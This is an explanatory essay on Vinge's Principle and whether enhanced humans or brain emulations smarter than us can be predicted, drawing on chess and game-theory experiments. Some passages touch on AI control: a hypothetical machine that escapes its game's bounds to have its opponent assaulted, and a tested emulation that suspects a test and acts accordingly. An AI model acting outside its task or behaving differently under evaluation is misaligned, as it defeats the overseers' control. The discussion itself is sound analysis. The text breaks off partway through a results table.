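# Can we predict enhanced and emulated humans who are smarter than we are?

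## What does it mean to say that a smarter mind cannot be predicted?

Vinge's Principle is the claim that a less intelligent mind cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one, at least in any field too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is a chess computer, but the principle is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who ran into the difficulty while trying to write about a human.

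In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with surgically raised, roughly human intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. Vinge thought the important story was the sequel, about the first amplified human. Vinge once tried to write something like it, and the rejection letter from *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge accepted this. Extending the technology by one plausible step had led to a character whose thoughts no existing author could work out.

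A novelist can fake some kinds of cleverness. A character can recall any fact the author is able to look up, and can improvise in a second a speech that took the author a month to write. But the author cannot give the character an idea that the author would never have had.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on the theory of artificial intelligence, turns this into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose a spectator could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move. The spectator could then play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves without a machine's help. The argument requires a rich domain, meaning one in which the observer does not already know the best move. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain, because a genius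 plays it no better than a careful child. Chess is, and so is most of what adults do, though whether the argument carries over intact from chess to people is a separate question.

An observer can still predict the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, yet they expected it to win. As they made it stronger, they became more confident that it would win but less sure which move it would make. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

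Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator with no idea which is best gives each a 5 per cent chance. Now suppose a second player picks among the same 20 moves at random. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A bizarre move from the random player is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably has a point that the spectator missed.

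The spectator's confidence about how the game will end rests entirely on knowing Deep Blue's goal. Its programmers gave it only one, and it had no means of acquiring another. An amplified human is a harder case because nobody gives a person a single goal.

### Faster minds and better minds

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished two meanings of "smarter". A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster. If you were locked in your house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out within some years of your own time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, and doubted that it would produce a single human insight even after living through a thousand years.

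This difference affects whether more time would help us predict a smarter mind. At a million to one, an hour of the fast mind's thinking corresponds to about 114 years of ours. An ordinary observer could understand every step but would never have time to go through them all. With a mind that is better in kind, more time might not help at all, just as it doesn't help the dog. A reader commenting under the Arbital entry argues that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so "predict" each move, though long after it was played. On that view, Deep Blue is closer to a fast mind than to one that is better in kind.

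### Enhanced humans and emulations

From here on, an enhanced human means a biological person whom genetic, medical or electronic means have made much more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The online essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which argues for making such people, sets a target of seven standard deviations above the mean, or about 105 IQ points. Chance alone would produce that level in roughly one person in a trillion, so there is probably nobody alive to study. The essay favors starting a pregnancy from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. It optimistically puts the limit for gene editing in adult brains at two or three standard deviations, because by adulthood many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the brain's early learning periods are over. Implants linking one brain region to another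 would probably need more than a million connections to make a major difference. Current ones have fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes tend to kill neurons where they are inserted.

Embryo selection, the nearest thing on the market, is far weaker. Companies compare the embryos from a round of IVF by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and parents choose among them. Nucleus Genomics includes intelligence among its predictions, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). A scientist at its competitor Herasight has advertised gains of up to 9 IQ points, a claim that Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) treats somewhat suspiciously. Even if that claim is true, 9 points is 0.6 standard deviations. According to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), professional organisations have called the sales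 pitch premature and reckless, and scientists disagree with one another. Embryo editing is at an earlier stage. The start-up that Stein visited for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) is still testing its methods, and it is targeting genes that cause disease.

Someone genetically enhanced as an embryo has no earlier adult self, so we can ask only whether they turn out like other people, not whether their original motives survived. We can ask what happens to a known person's motives in the case of enhanced adults, and the question is sharpest for emulations.

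An emulation, or upload, is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation must match them by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

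What we know about a person should help us predict a computer model of her only if the model's behavior comes from the same reasons as hers. A good imitation is likely to fail in situations unlike those it learned from, and suddenly becoming much more intelligent would be an extremely unfamiliar situation.

Emulation of a human being is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but fully proofread only 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The company Eon Systems has a software copy of 139,255 fly neurons that walks and grooms in a simulated body, but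 Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that it cannot form a memory. After popular videos showed virtual flies playing computer games, Mineault (2026) stated in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the 2025 report, says human emulation is likely a few decades away.

A recent experiment suggests that it may be hard to know whether an emulation is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly but was biologically meaningless, as the experimenters intended, because worms have no legs. If lifelike walking doesn't prove that a simulated fly is faithful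 to a real one, then lifelike conversation is only weak evidence that an emulated person is faithful to the original. The emulation could pass for that person while having quite different motives.

### Motives, goals, strategies and actions

Predicting a person can mean predicting her motive, goal, strategy or action. Suppose a woman's elderly father has started to fall at home. Her *motive* is affection for him, which she felt before the falls and will still feel after they stop. That motive and her beliefs lead her to a *goal*, which is for him to live safely. Her *strategy* is to move him into a ground-floor flat near her own. Her *action* is to ring a particular letting agent at ten on Tuesday morning.

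An old friend of hers could predict the affection very confidently and the goal fairly confidently. The friend might guess the flat, but would have no chance of guessing the phone call. If the woman were much more intelligent, she might notice that the falls began when her father changed his blood-pressure tablets, and ring the doctor instead. The friend would then be wrong about the action and the strategy but right about the goal.

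Her goals can also change while her affection for her father stays the same. Suppose she realizes that he would rather risk a fall than live under supervision, and that she had been soothing her own worry as much as looking after him. She might then stop aiming to keep him safe and try to help him have the life he wants. In that case, the friend would have misjudged her goal.

In its strict form, Vinge's Principle concerns only actions. Vingean uncertainty adds that an observer who knows an agent's goal can often still predict the outcome. Observers knew that Deep Blue's goal was to win at chess, but they have to infer a person's goal from that person's motives and beliefs. Greater intelligence improves the beliefs, and the motives might change too, either through the enhancement itself or because the person decides to change them.

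### The argument from familiarity

Many people feel they would sooner trust an enhanced or emulated human than an artificial mind of equal power. The best reason is that people have watched one another go wrong for as long as there have been records. We know about vanity and self-deception, and about what flattery and unchecked power do to someone who used to be decent. A human-derived mind (an enhanced human or an emulation) starts out with the same motives as other people, so we know which failures to look for. If the person was already an adult, we can also look at how they have behaved so far. An artificial mind might fail in some way that nobody has thought to check for. This argument from familiarity does not depend on forecasting any single action, so Vinge's Principle alone does not refute it.

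A weaker version of the argument appears in the 2025 emulation report, among the reasons people give for pursuing the field: AI systems with an architecture like ours might be easier to align with human values. In a 1993 essay, Vinge called amplifying humans an easier road to superhumanity than building a machine from scratch, and had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but could not conclude that it was. Vinge wrote that evolution has left humans with a habit of treating competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign. On this view, an enhanced human could be familiar and easy to predict but still dangerous.

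The more basic challenge is to the claim that such minds would be familiar. Everything we know about how people go wrong comes from minds of ordinary ability, each with one body and no direct access to its own workings. Those limits may explain much of the patterns we recognise. A tyrant needs other people to carry out orders, and eventually dies. Someone ashamed of their temper can spend twenty years learning to manage it but cannot reduce it directly. An emulation might staff a whole government with copies of itself, or remove its temper in an afternoon, along with whatever else was attached to it. Vinge thought that copying and merging pieces of the self would be an essential feature of strongly superhuman minds, and history has no examples of people doing this. Affection or envy might survive these changes intact, so this does not refute the argument, but we cannot settle the matter from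 the historical record.

An emulation's values may also be altered or distorted before anyone makes it smarter. The essay on amplification methods rates this danger higher for emulations than for any other route, because the structures beneath the cortex carry an especially large share of a person's values. These structures are also more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more scientific work. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The upload might then reason just as the original did but care about somewhat different things, and people who knew the original well might be especially slow to notice.

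## Why would a weaker mind fail to predict a stronger one's actions?

The argument about Deep Blue has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If a weaker player could always predict the stronger player's move, the weaker player could make that move and so play equally well.
2. The weaker player does not play equally well.
3. So the weaker player cannot always predict the stronger player's move.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is usually easy to confirm, because the weaker player keeps losing. The first is reliable in chess, where anyone who can name a move can also make it, but less reliable elsewhere. A listener may know exactly which notes a concert pianist will play next and still be unable to play them. The argument therefore has to be limited to choosing actions, not carrying them out, and to people who have the same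 options.

The prediction must also be specific enough to act on. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a chess player who knows that she and her identical twin always make the same moves in endgames. If she hears that her twin faced the same position yesterday, she can predict that she will make "the same move", but she still doesn't know whether to move the knight or the bishop. Much of what we know about other people is like this. The friend of the woman whose father keeps falling could safely predict that the woman will do whatever she thinks best for him, but not whether she will ring the letting agent or the doctor.

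The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), put the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

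Lost games support the second premise in the chess version, but Yampolskiy's version rests it on a definition, so a lot depends on what "smarter" means. Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) classed the proof as less than rigorous in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, because it relies on a definition of "superhuman" that it never states. An enhanced human with an IQ far above that of anyone alive would be smarter in one sense, but she might still be mediocre at choosing birthday presents or business partners. The argument applies to her only in areas where she chooses better than the observer.

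### How much prediction is still possible

The conclusion that a weaker mind cannot always predict a stronger one would be true even if the weaker mind missed only one move, so its predictions could still be right nearly every time. Yampolskiy accepts that we may be able to predict better than chance, and Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

Suppose the weaker player plays whatever move they expect the stronger player to make. They will do worse than the stronger player only when they predict wrongly and the move they play instead is inferior. If those mistakes did little harm in total, copying would make the weaker player almost as good as the stronger one. So if the weaker player is already playing as well as they can, the total harm from their wrong predictions must be at least as large as the gap in strength.

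From that we can infer how much the errors must affect the outcome, but not how many there are. A spectator might foresee 38 moves of a 40-move game and miss the two that win it. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that our surprise should be proportional to the difference in intelligence. The copying argument supports something like this only if we measure surprise by how much the errors affect the outcome. We need experiments to find out how often observers are right in practice.

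Someone can predict most single moves correctly and still be unlikely to predict a whole game. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they have only about a 13 per cent chance of predicting 40 moves in a row. A decent club player might narrow the next move down to three candidates, which is very useful for preparing a reply, but three candidates at each of 40 moves make about 12 billion billion possible sequences.

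The argument applies only in rich domains, and even those contain many easy decisions. A genius in a burning house leaves by the nearest safe door, and we can predict that as confidently as we can for anyone else. Many of an enhanced person's everyday actions might be just as predictable.

People can easily misjudge which situations are simple, though. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses and so can only draw against a competent human. Now suppose the machine finds a way to use its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent in the face. Although the game is simple, the machine plays it in a complicated world, which gives it options outside the game. Similarly, an enhanced worker who is offered a choice of two contracts may do something the employer hadn't considered, such as buying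 the building.

### Working out the move with help

The reader of Arbital suggested working through Deep Blue's program on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a minute without stopping would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The reader concluded that Vinge's Principle applies to such machines only if there is a time limit, and that seems right.

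A person who follows Deep Blue's program step by step is in effect a very slow Deep Blue. The person and the program together play as well as the machine, so this is not a counterexample to the first premise, but the skill comes from the program. Similarly, if a smarter person tells us her plans, we can predict her actions quite easily, provided she is honest and doesn't change her mind, but we are relying on her intelligence to do it.

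The objection is much more serious for an emulation than for an enhanced human, because an emulation is a program and nobody has such a program for an enhanced human. An emulation's operators could save its state, start a second copy, give that copy the same inputs and run it ahead of the original. If the computation is deterministic and the inputs match exactly, the original will go on to do what the copy did, and the operators would have perfectly predicted a mind far more intelligent than their own.

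In practice, the operators would have trouble giving the copy the right inputs. If the emulation is about to negotiate with someone, they need to know what the other person will say, and a slightly different remark might lead to a different decision. They also need enough computing power to keep the copy ahead of the original. Running a copy doesn't help an unaided observer who has ten seconds to reply to the emulation.

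In an online essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a model good enough to control a dangerous agent would be much like that agent, and just as much in need of prediction. They draw on the "good regulator theorem" from 1970. As they state it, any system that controls another in the face of random disturbances must share its structure. Their argument holds for an emulation tested by running a copy of her, because the copy is a second person of the same superhuman ability, who may suspect that she is in a test and act accordingly. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about the best possible regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being the best. Operators might get useful rough forecasts from a much cruder model, though it would not predict her exact actions.

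Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated, because there is no shortcut to the result. An outsider with enough data about someone's brain might be able to work out whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take much more computing than the choice itself. An emulation who ran a copy to find out what she was going to decide would be making the decision on another machine. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't prove their claim from first principles, and they concede that people often predict themselves well enough, as when you are fairly sure, without giving it any thought, that you won't have ice cream for dinner.

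### Recognising a good move

Recognising a good answer can be much easier than finding one. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 works.

An observer who could recognise the best option when they saw it could predict a stronger player if they could also list all the options. They would pick out the best one and expect the player to choose it. In chess the list is short, so anyone who could recognise the best move on sight could also find it. Chess is hard because a good move often doesn't look good until you have seen what it leads to. In most of life there are too many options to list, and being able to recognise the best one doesn't help until somebody has thought of it.

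Even when we fail to predict a smarter mind's plan, we have some ability to judge it once we hear it, so we don't have to trust that mind blindly. Suppose a woman whose father keeps falling rings his doctor, which her friend didn't foresee. When the woman mentions that the falls began when he changed his tablets, the friend can see immediately that ringing the doctor is better than moving him to a new flat.

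We can't recognise a good plan when it depends on facts we don't have. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They would understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a good solution because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. If you switched on a real air conditioner, they would notice the cold air. They could therefore judge the result but not the plan, which is a serious weakness if they have to approve the plan first.

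Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when we can't think of all the strategies it might use, and *strongly* uncontainable when we wouldn't recognise its winning strategies even if we saw them in advance. An agent with a brain no better than ours can be uncontainable if it knows more than we do. Yampolskiy quotes a remark from Arbital that the tenth century could not contain the twentieth, although everyone in both was a biological human. An enhanced person who had also made a few decades' worth of discoveries in private would have both a better brain and more knowledge than us.

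There is more room for such surprises in domains we understand less well. We know chemistry well enough to be confident that even a very intelligent person will not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. But human psychology is complicated, we understand it only partly, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. That is a little worrying, because an enhanced human or an emulation would mostly be dealing with other people.

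### Predicting an invention

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any difference in ability. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences history, and that we can't predict by rational methods what people will come to know. If we could predict a future discovery, Popper argued, we would already know it, and then it wouldn't be a future discovery.

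In chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre retells Popper's example of why inventions can't be predicted in detail. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and by doing so invents the wheel, so its invention is no longer in the future. As The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains, this is one of four sources of "systematic unpredictability" that MacIntyre finds in human affairs. The others are people's inability to predict decisions they haven't yet made, which go on to affect everyone else, their attempts to outguess each other, and accident.

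MacIntyre limits the point about inventions to ideas that are *radically* new. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone built a practical one because he already had the concepts of a bird and a machine, and only had to combine them.

A Mises Wire article argues that Popper's second step is true merely by definition. A professor might tell a class that they won't know the answers to some of the exam questions, because it's impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper has not shown by logic that people in the future will know things we don't. The article accepts that they probably will, based on past experience. It also mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set, so a forecast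 can be right in outline while missing all the details.

The Deep Blue argument is better supported here, because the machine's wins are evidence that it finds moves its opponents do not. Yampolskiy's version is weaker, because defining a superintelligence as smarter than any person does not show that one will ever exist.

The two arguments also cover different cases. Noticing that someone's falls began with a change of tablets takes no new concept, so Popper's argument doesn't apply to the friend who missed it. She could have thought of it but didn't, which is the kind of failure Vinge's Principle describes. Popper's argument, however, applies between equals and even to oneself. An enhanced scientist could no more describe her own next radically new idea in advance than we could. Popper said that a more formal proof was possible, and he later published it in *The Open Universe*. The blog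 essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the point reasonable in the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*.

### When equals try to predict each other

People trying to outguess each other may fail even if they are equally intelligent. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a version of this for perfectly rational players. Their main example is matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match; otherwise B wins. If the prize is always a dollar, each player does best by choosing heads half the time at random. Neither can predict the other's next choice, but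 each knows the odds the other is using, which Foster and Young count as good prediction.

In a variant of the game with different prizes, A gets an ice cream if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, B gets a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which penny shows heads. The players have fixed tastes, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

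Suppose B seems to have been alternating, so A expects tails next and plays tails to match it. If B is also a good predictor, B will predict this and play heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. Whenever both players settle on a definite choice, at least one of them has predicted badly. They can avoid this only if someone chooses at random, but a perfectly rational player does that only when the two options are *exactly* equally attractive. If B thinks there is a 12.7 per cent chance that A will play heads, B's preferences among the outcomes must make heads and tails equally attractive at precisely that figure. At any point in the game, B could have arrived at only finitely many forecasts, but preferences can vary continuously, so the probability of an exact balance is zero.

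That reasoning covers players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, in a class of two-person games where one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If the players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs and learn only from the moves they observe, it is practically certain that at least one of them never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts never shrinks to zero. The forecasts needn't be wrong all the time, only "a positive fraction of the time", according to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*.

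Both players in Foster and Young's game are perfectly rational, so a gap in ability does not explain why they fail to predict each other, and a better learning rule would not help. Each player acts on a forecast, the other sees the action and adjusts, and the adjustment spoils the next forecast. Someone who only watches does not trigger these adjustments, and Foster and Young note that an observer may well see regular patterns in the players' average behavior. A government trying to outguess a hostile emulation would be in the position of a player, and it would also be less intelligent than its opponent.

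The result also depends on how little the players know at the start. Foster and Young discuss an earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It shows that rational players do learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. Starting with roughly the right idea of how an opponent thinks would therefore help, and long experience of other people might supply that. But the economist John Nachbar replied that the condition may be very hard to meet in practice. It would be harder still to meet against an opponent who uses strategies no human has tried.

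### Surprise without greater intelligence

Being unable to predict someone does not show that they are smarter than you. According to Arbital, an agent can be cognitively uncontainable while being less competent overall, if it looks for solutions where people find it hard to look. Small children can surprise their parents in this way. In most stories about computer programs doing something bizarre and unexpected, the programs were not brilliant, but they tried things that would not have occurred to the programmers.

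An emulation might surprise us in this way on its first day, before anyone has made it more intelligent. Suppose an ordinary accountant, newly emulated, has a year's receipts to sort by lunchtime. She might start 200 copies of herself and give each of them a day or two's worth. The idea isn't particularly clever, but her old colleagues might not think of it, because she could never do it before. The numbered argument doesn't cover this case, because it compares people who have the same options.

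If two agents have the same options in a rich domain and one chooses better, the weaker one, working without help and in the time available, cannot predict all of the stronger one's actions in enough detail to copy them. The actions it mispredicts must also matter enough to account for the difference in how well the two agents choose. This applies to enhanced humans and emulations as much as to chess computers, but the weaker agent may still know what the stronger one wants.

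## How well do people predict more able players in games and experiments?

Games are useful for measuring how often observers predict a stronger player correctly, because everyone knows what the players want and researchers can measure the gap in ability. One of the simplest is a guessing game that the French magazine *Jeux et Stratégie* used as a tiebreaker for its readers in 1981. In the version economists use now, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

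If you expect the others to choose at random, you expect their average to be about 50, so you should say 33. But if they have all thought of that, they will say 33 and you should say 22. If they have thought of that too, you should say 15, and so on down to zero, the only number that everyone can choose without anyone wishing they had chosen differently. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning. Choosing at random is level 0, saying 33 is level 1 and saying 22 is level 2.

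A level-1 player can't anticipate a level-2 player, for much the same reason that a weak chess player can't anticipate Deep Blue. If she expected the others to say 22, as level-2 players do, she would say 15, which would make her a level-3 player.

The number someone names doesn't show how far they can reason. Most people who can get from 33 to 22 could carry on multiplying by two thirds. They may stop at 22 because they expect everyone else to say 33. If they are right, they beat anyone who reasoned all the way to zero. Researchers therefore have to measure ability separately to find out whether more able people are harder to predict.

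### Playing against cleverer people

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had 780 students at the University of Arizona play a number-choosing game in groups of three. Each student first took a Raven test, a standard measure of reasoning ability, with 60 visual puzzles. Gill and Prowse split the students in each session into a top half and a bottom half by score, then formed groups of only high scorers, only low scorers, or a mix. All the players knew which half they and their opponents came from. Each group played ten rounds. In each round, the player whose number was closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6, and the players then saw each other's numbers.

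In the first round the two halves chose similar numbers, averaging 42.9 and 43.6, but a difference appeared as they learned. In the mixed groups, high scorers earned $3.56 more than low scorers over the ten rounds, in a game where the average player earned $20. Both chose nearly the same numbers on average, so the high scorers' advantage must have come from picking the right number for the particular round.

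Gill and Prowse then estimated which levels the players were using. After the first round, level 0 means repeating the group's last average, and level 1 means naming 70 per cent of it. High scorers averaged level 1.97 against other high scorers and 1.76 in mixed groups, so they reasoned further when they knew their opponents could too. Low scorers averaged 1.63 among themselves and 1.52 in mixed groups. That difference is small enough to be chance, and if low scorers had been trying to keep up with cleverer opponents, their average level should have been higher in mixed groups.

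Low scorers in mixed groups would have earned more by adjusting. By the same estimates, they earned $7.75 less than they would have with the best approach, compared with $5.75 less for low scorers playing each other. The gap in ability was also fairly modest, averaging seven points on the 60-point test.

It's less clear that the low scorers were *unable* to adjust. In the separate groups, about two thirds of both high and low scorers moved up a level during the game. In the mixed groups, 60 per cent of high scorers did, but only 28 per cent of low scorers did. Gill and Prowse suggest that earning less may have discouraged the low scorers.

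Alaoui and Penta's theory in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016) would explain the result without assuming discouragement. In it, people behave as if they reason about an opponent until another step isn't worth the effort. If they consider the opponent less sophisticated, they act on fewer steps than they have worked out, because they expect the opponent to stop early. If they consider the opponent more sophisticated, they act on every step they have worked out, but they can't work out how the opponent will outthink them, even if they are quite sure it will happen.

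Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on 120 students in Barcelona. In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one fewer than the other gets 20 extra, and if both ask for the same number, they each get 10 extra. The obvious choice is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. The researchers grouped half of the students by field, as science or humanities students, and the other half by whether they scored high or low on a reasoning test. They told each player which group their opponent came from.

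The scientists and high scorers asked for an average of 17.3 tokens against their own group and 17.7 against the other group, as if they expected less reasoning from it. The statistical evidence for this shift is weak. It is much stronger for a version in which, for example, a scientist played against a number that a humanities student had chosen for use against another humanities student, and the average rose to 18.0. As in Arizona, the players facing the stronger opponents made no real adjustment. The humanities students and low scorers asked for an average of 16.9 tokens against their own group and 16.8 against the supposedly more sophisticated one.

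However, they could evidently go further when they had a reason to. When Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 tokens to 80, the same students' average fell to 15.6. The bonus rose for both players, so the students may have thought harder or just expected their opponents to. Either way, how someone plays for low stakes is a poor guide to how they will play for high ones.

Reasoning further didn't always earn players more. The most profitable choices were 17 and 18. Two perfectly logical players would choose 11, where the chain of replies ends, but 11 was the least profitable choice in nearly every version.

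Knowing that someone is an expert reasoner may not help us much to predict what they will do. Gill and Prowse mention an example from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. Someone who works backwards from the last turn will conclude that the first player should end the game immediately. When the economists Palacios-Huerta and Volij ran the game at chess tournaments, every grandmaster who moved first did so. When Levitt, List and Sadoff repeated the experiment with similar players and stakes, none of the grandmasters did. Presumably the second group understood the logic just as well but expected their opponents to pass.

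### Are stronger chess players harder to predict?

Chess offers far more data and a much wider range of ability. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes a set of programs called Maia, designed to predict the move a person will make instead of finding the best one. Each program was trained on 12 million online games between players in one narrow rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 (well below average on the site) to 1900 (well above). Each program did best on players close to its own band, predicting 51 to 53 per cent of their moves correctly, and did worse on weaker or stronger players. The lowest accuracy for players rated between 1100 and 1900 was 46 per cent, when the 1900 program predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. In this study, at least, predicting weaker players from the games of stronger ones was no easier than the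 reverse.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested some of the same programs on three groups of players, the strongest of which they called masters. They also tested a new program, Maia-2, which had learned from players of all levels and took both players' ratings into account. The table gives the percentage of moves that each program predicted correctly.

| Whose games the program learned from | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
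|---|---|---|---|
| 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Players of all levels (Maia-2) | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

The chess program trained only on 1100-rated players predicted moves less accurately as the players got better, while the one trained on 1900-rated players became more accurate. Maia-2 predicted masters slightly more accurately than the lowest-rated group. Strong players seem to be harder to predict only when the observer has studied just weak ones.

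Strong players might even be easier to predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that programs predict good moves more accurately than bad ones. Positions usually have many more bad moves than good ones. Many have only one good move, often an obvious one such as recapturing a piece, and a strong player can be relied on to make it.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), by contrast, reports that its programs did notably badly on two skill groups, L1 and L7, which appear to be the weakest and strongest players. Its explanation is that these players really are more erratic. But its programs work mainly from the sequence of moves so far, and I put more weight on the results from Maia-2, which takes in the whole board position and had no such trouble with masters.

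Maia-3 is the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from online games, and it predicted the player's move 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent for the previous best program. The improvement was larger for stronger players, which suggests that some of their apparent unpredictability arose because earlier programs missed patterns in their play. No program that predicts a single move for each position could get close to 100 per cent, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves.

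These percentages are a poor guide to who will win, because an observer could predict most of a stronger player's moves and still have almost no chance of beating them. The 1100 and 1900 Maia programs predicted the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so players at the two levels probably choose alike much of the time. But according to Tang and colleagues, a player with a lead of 200 rating points wins about three games in four. If every 200 points triples the odds in this way, a player with an 800-point lead, the gap between these two levels, wins about 80 games for every one lost.

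Being much stronger than someone doesn't make them easy to predict, either. Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human, matched people's moves only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. It did better on strong players than on weak ones, even with its search cut short to weaken its play. Maia became less accurate when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it look ahead at where each move would lead. An enhanced human, however intelligent, might likewise have to study ordinary people carefully before she could predict them.

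The best predictions in these chess studies come from programs trained on more games than anyone could study in a lifetime. An unaided human spectator would probably do worse.

### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then improved by playing against different versions of itself, as Google DeepMind explains. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators. The most famous was move 37, and Google DeepMind's account of the match, reproduced on the website History of Information, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

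A spectator who knew that AlphaGo played oddly would have given odd moves a higher chance than that, but wouldn't have known which one to expect. Recognising the move's merits was much easier than predicting it. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, was baffled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 that AlphaGo had already placed.

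According to the same account, Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it led to his only win. AlphaGo won the match but did not predict this move.

### Can people learn to expect the surprise?

Fan Hui could appreciate move 37 once he had seen it, but being able to predict such moves would be more useful. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether people can learn to do this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying any human games.

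Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal workings for patterns that correspond to plans. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games, and turned them into chess puzzles. Four of the world's best grandmasters tried some of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and the lines of play it had calculated, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

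| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
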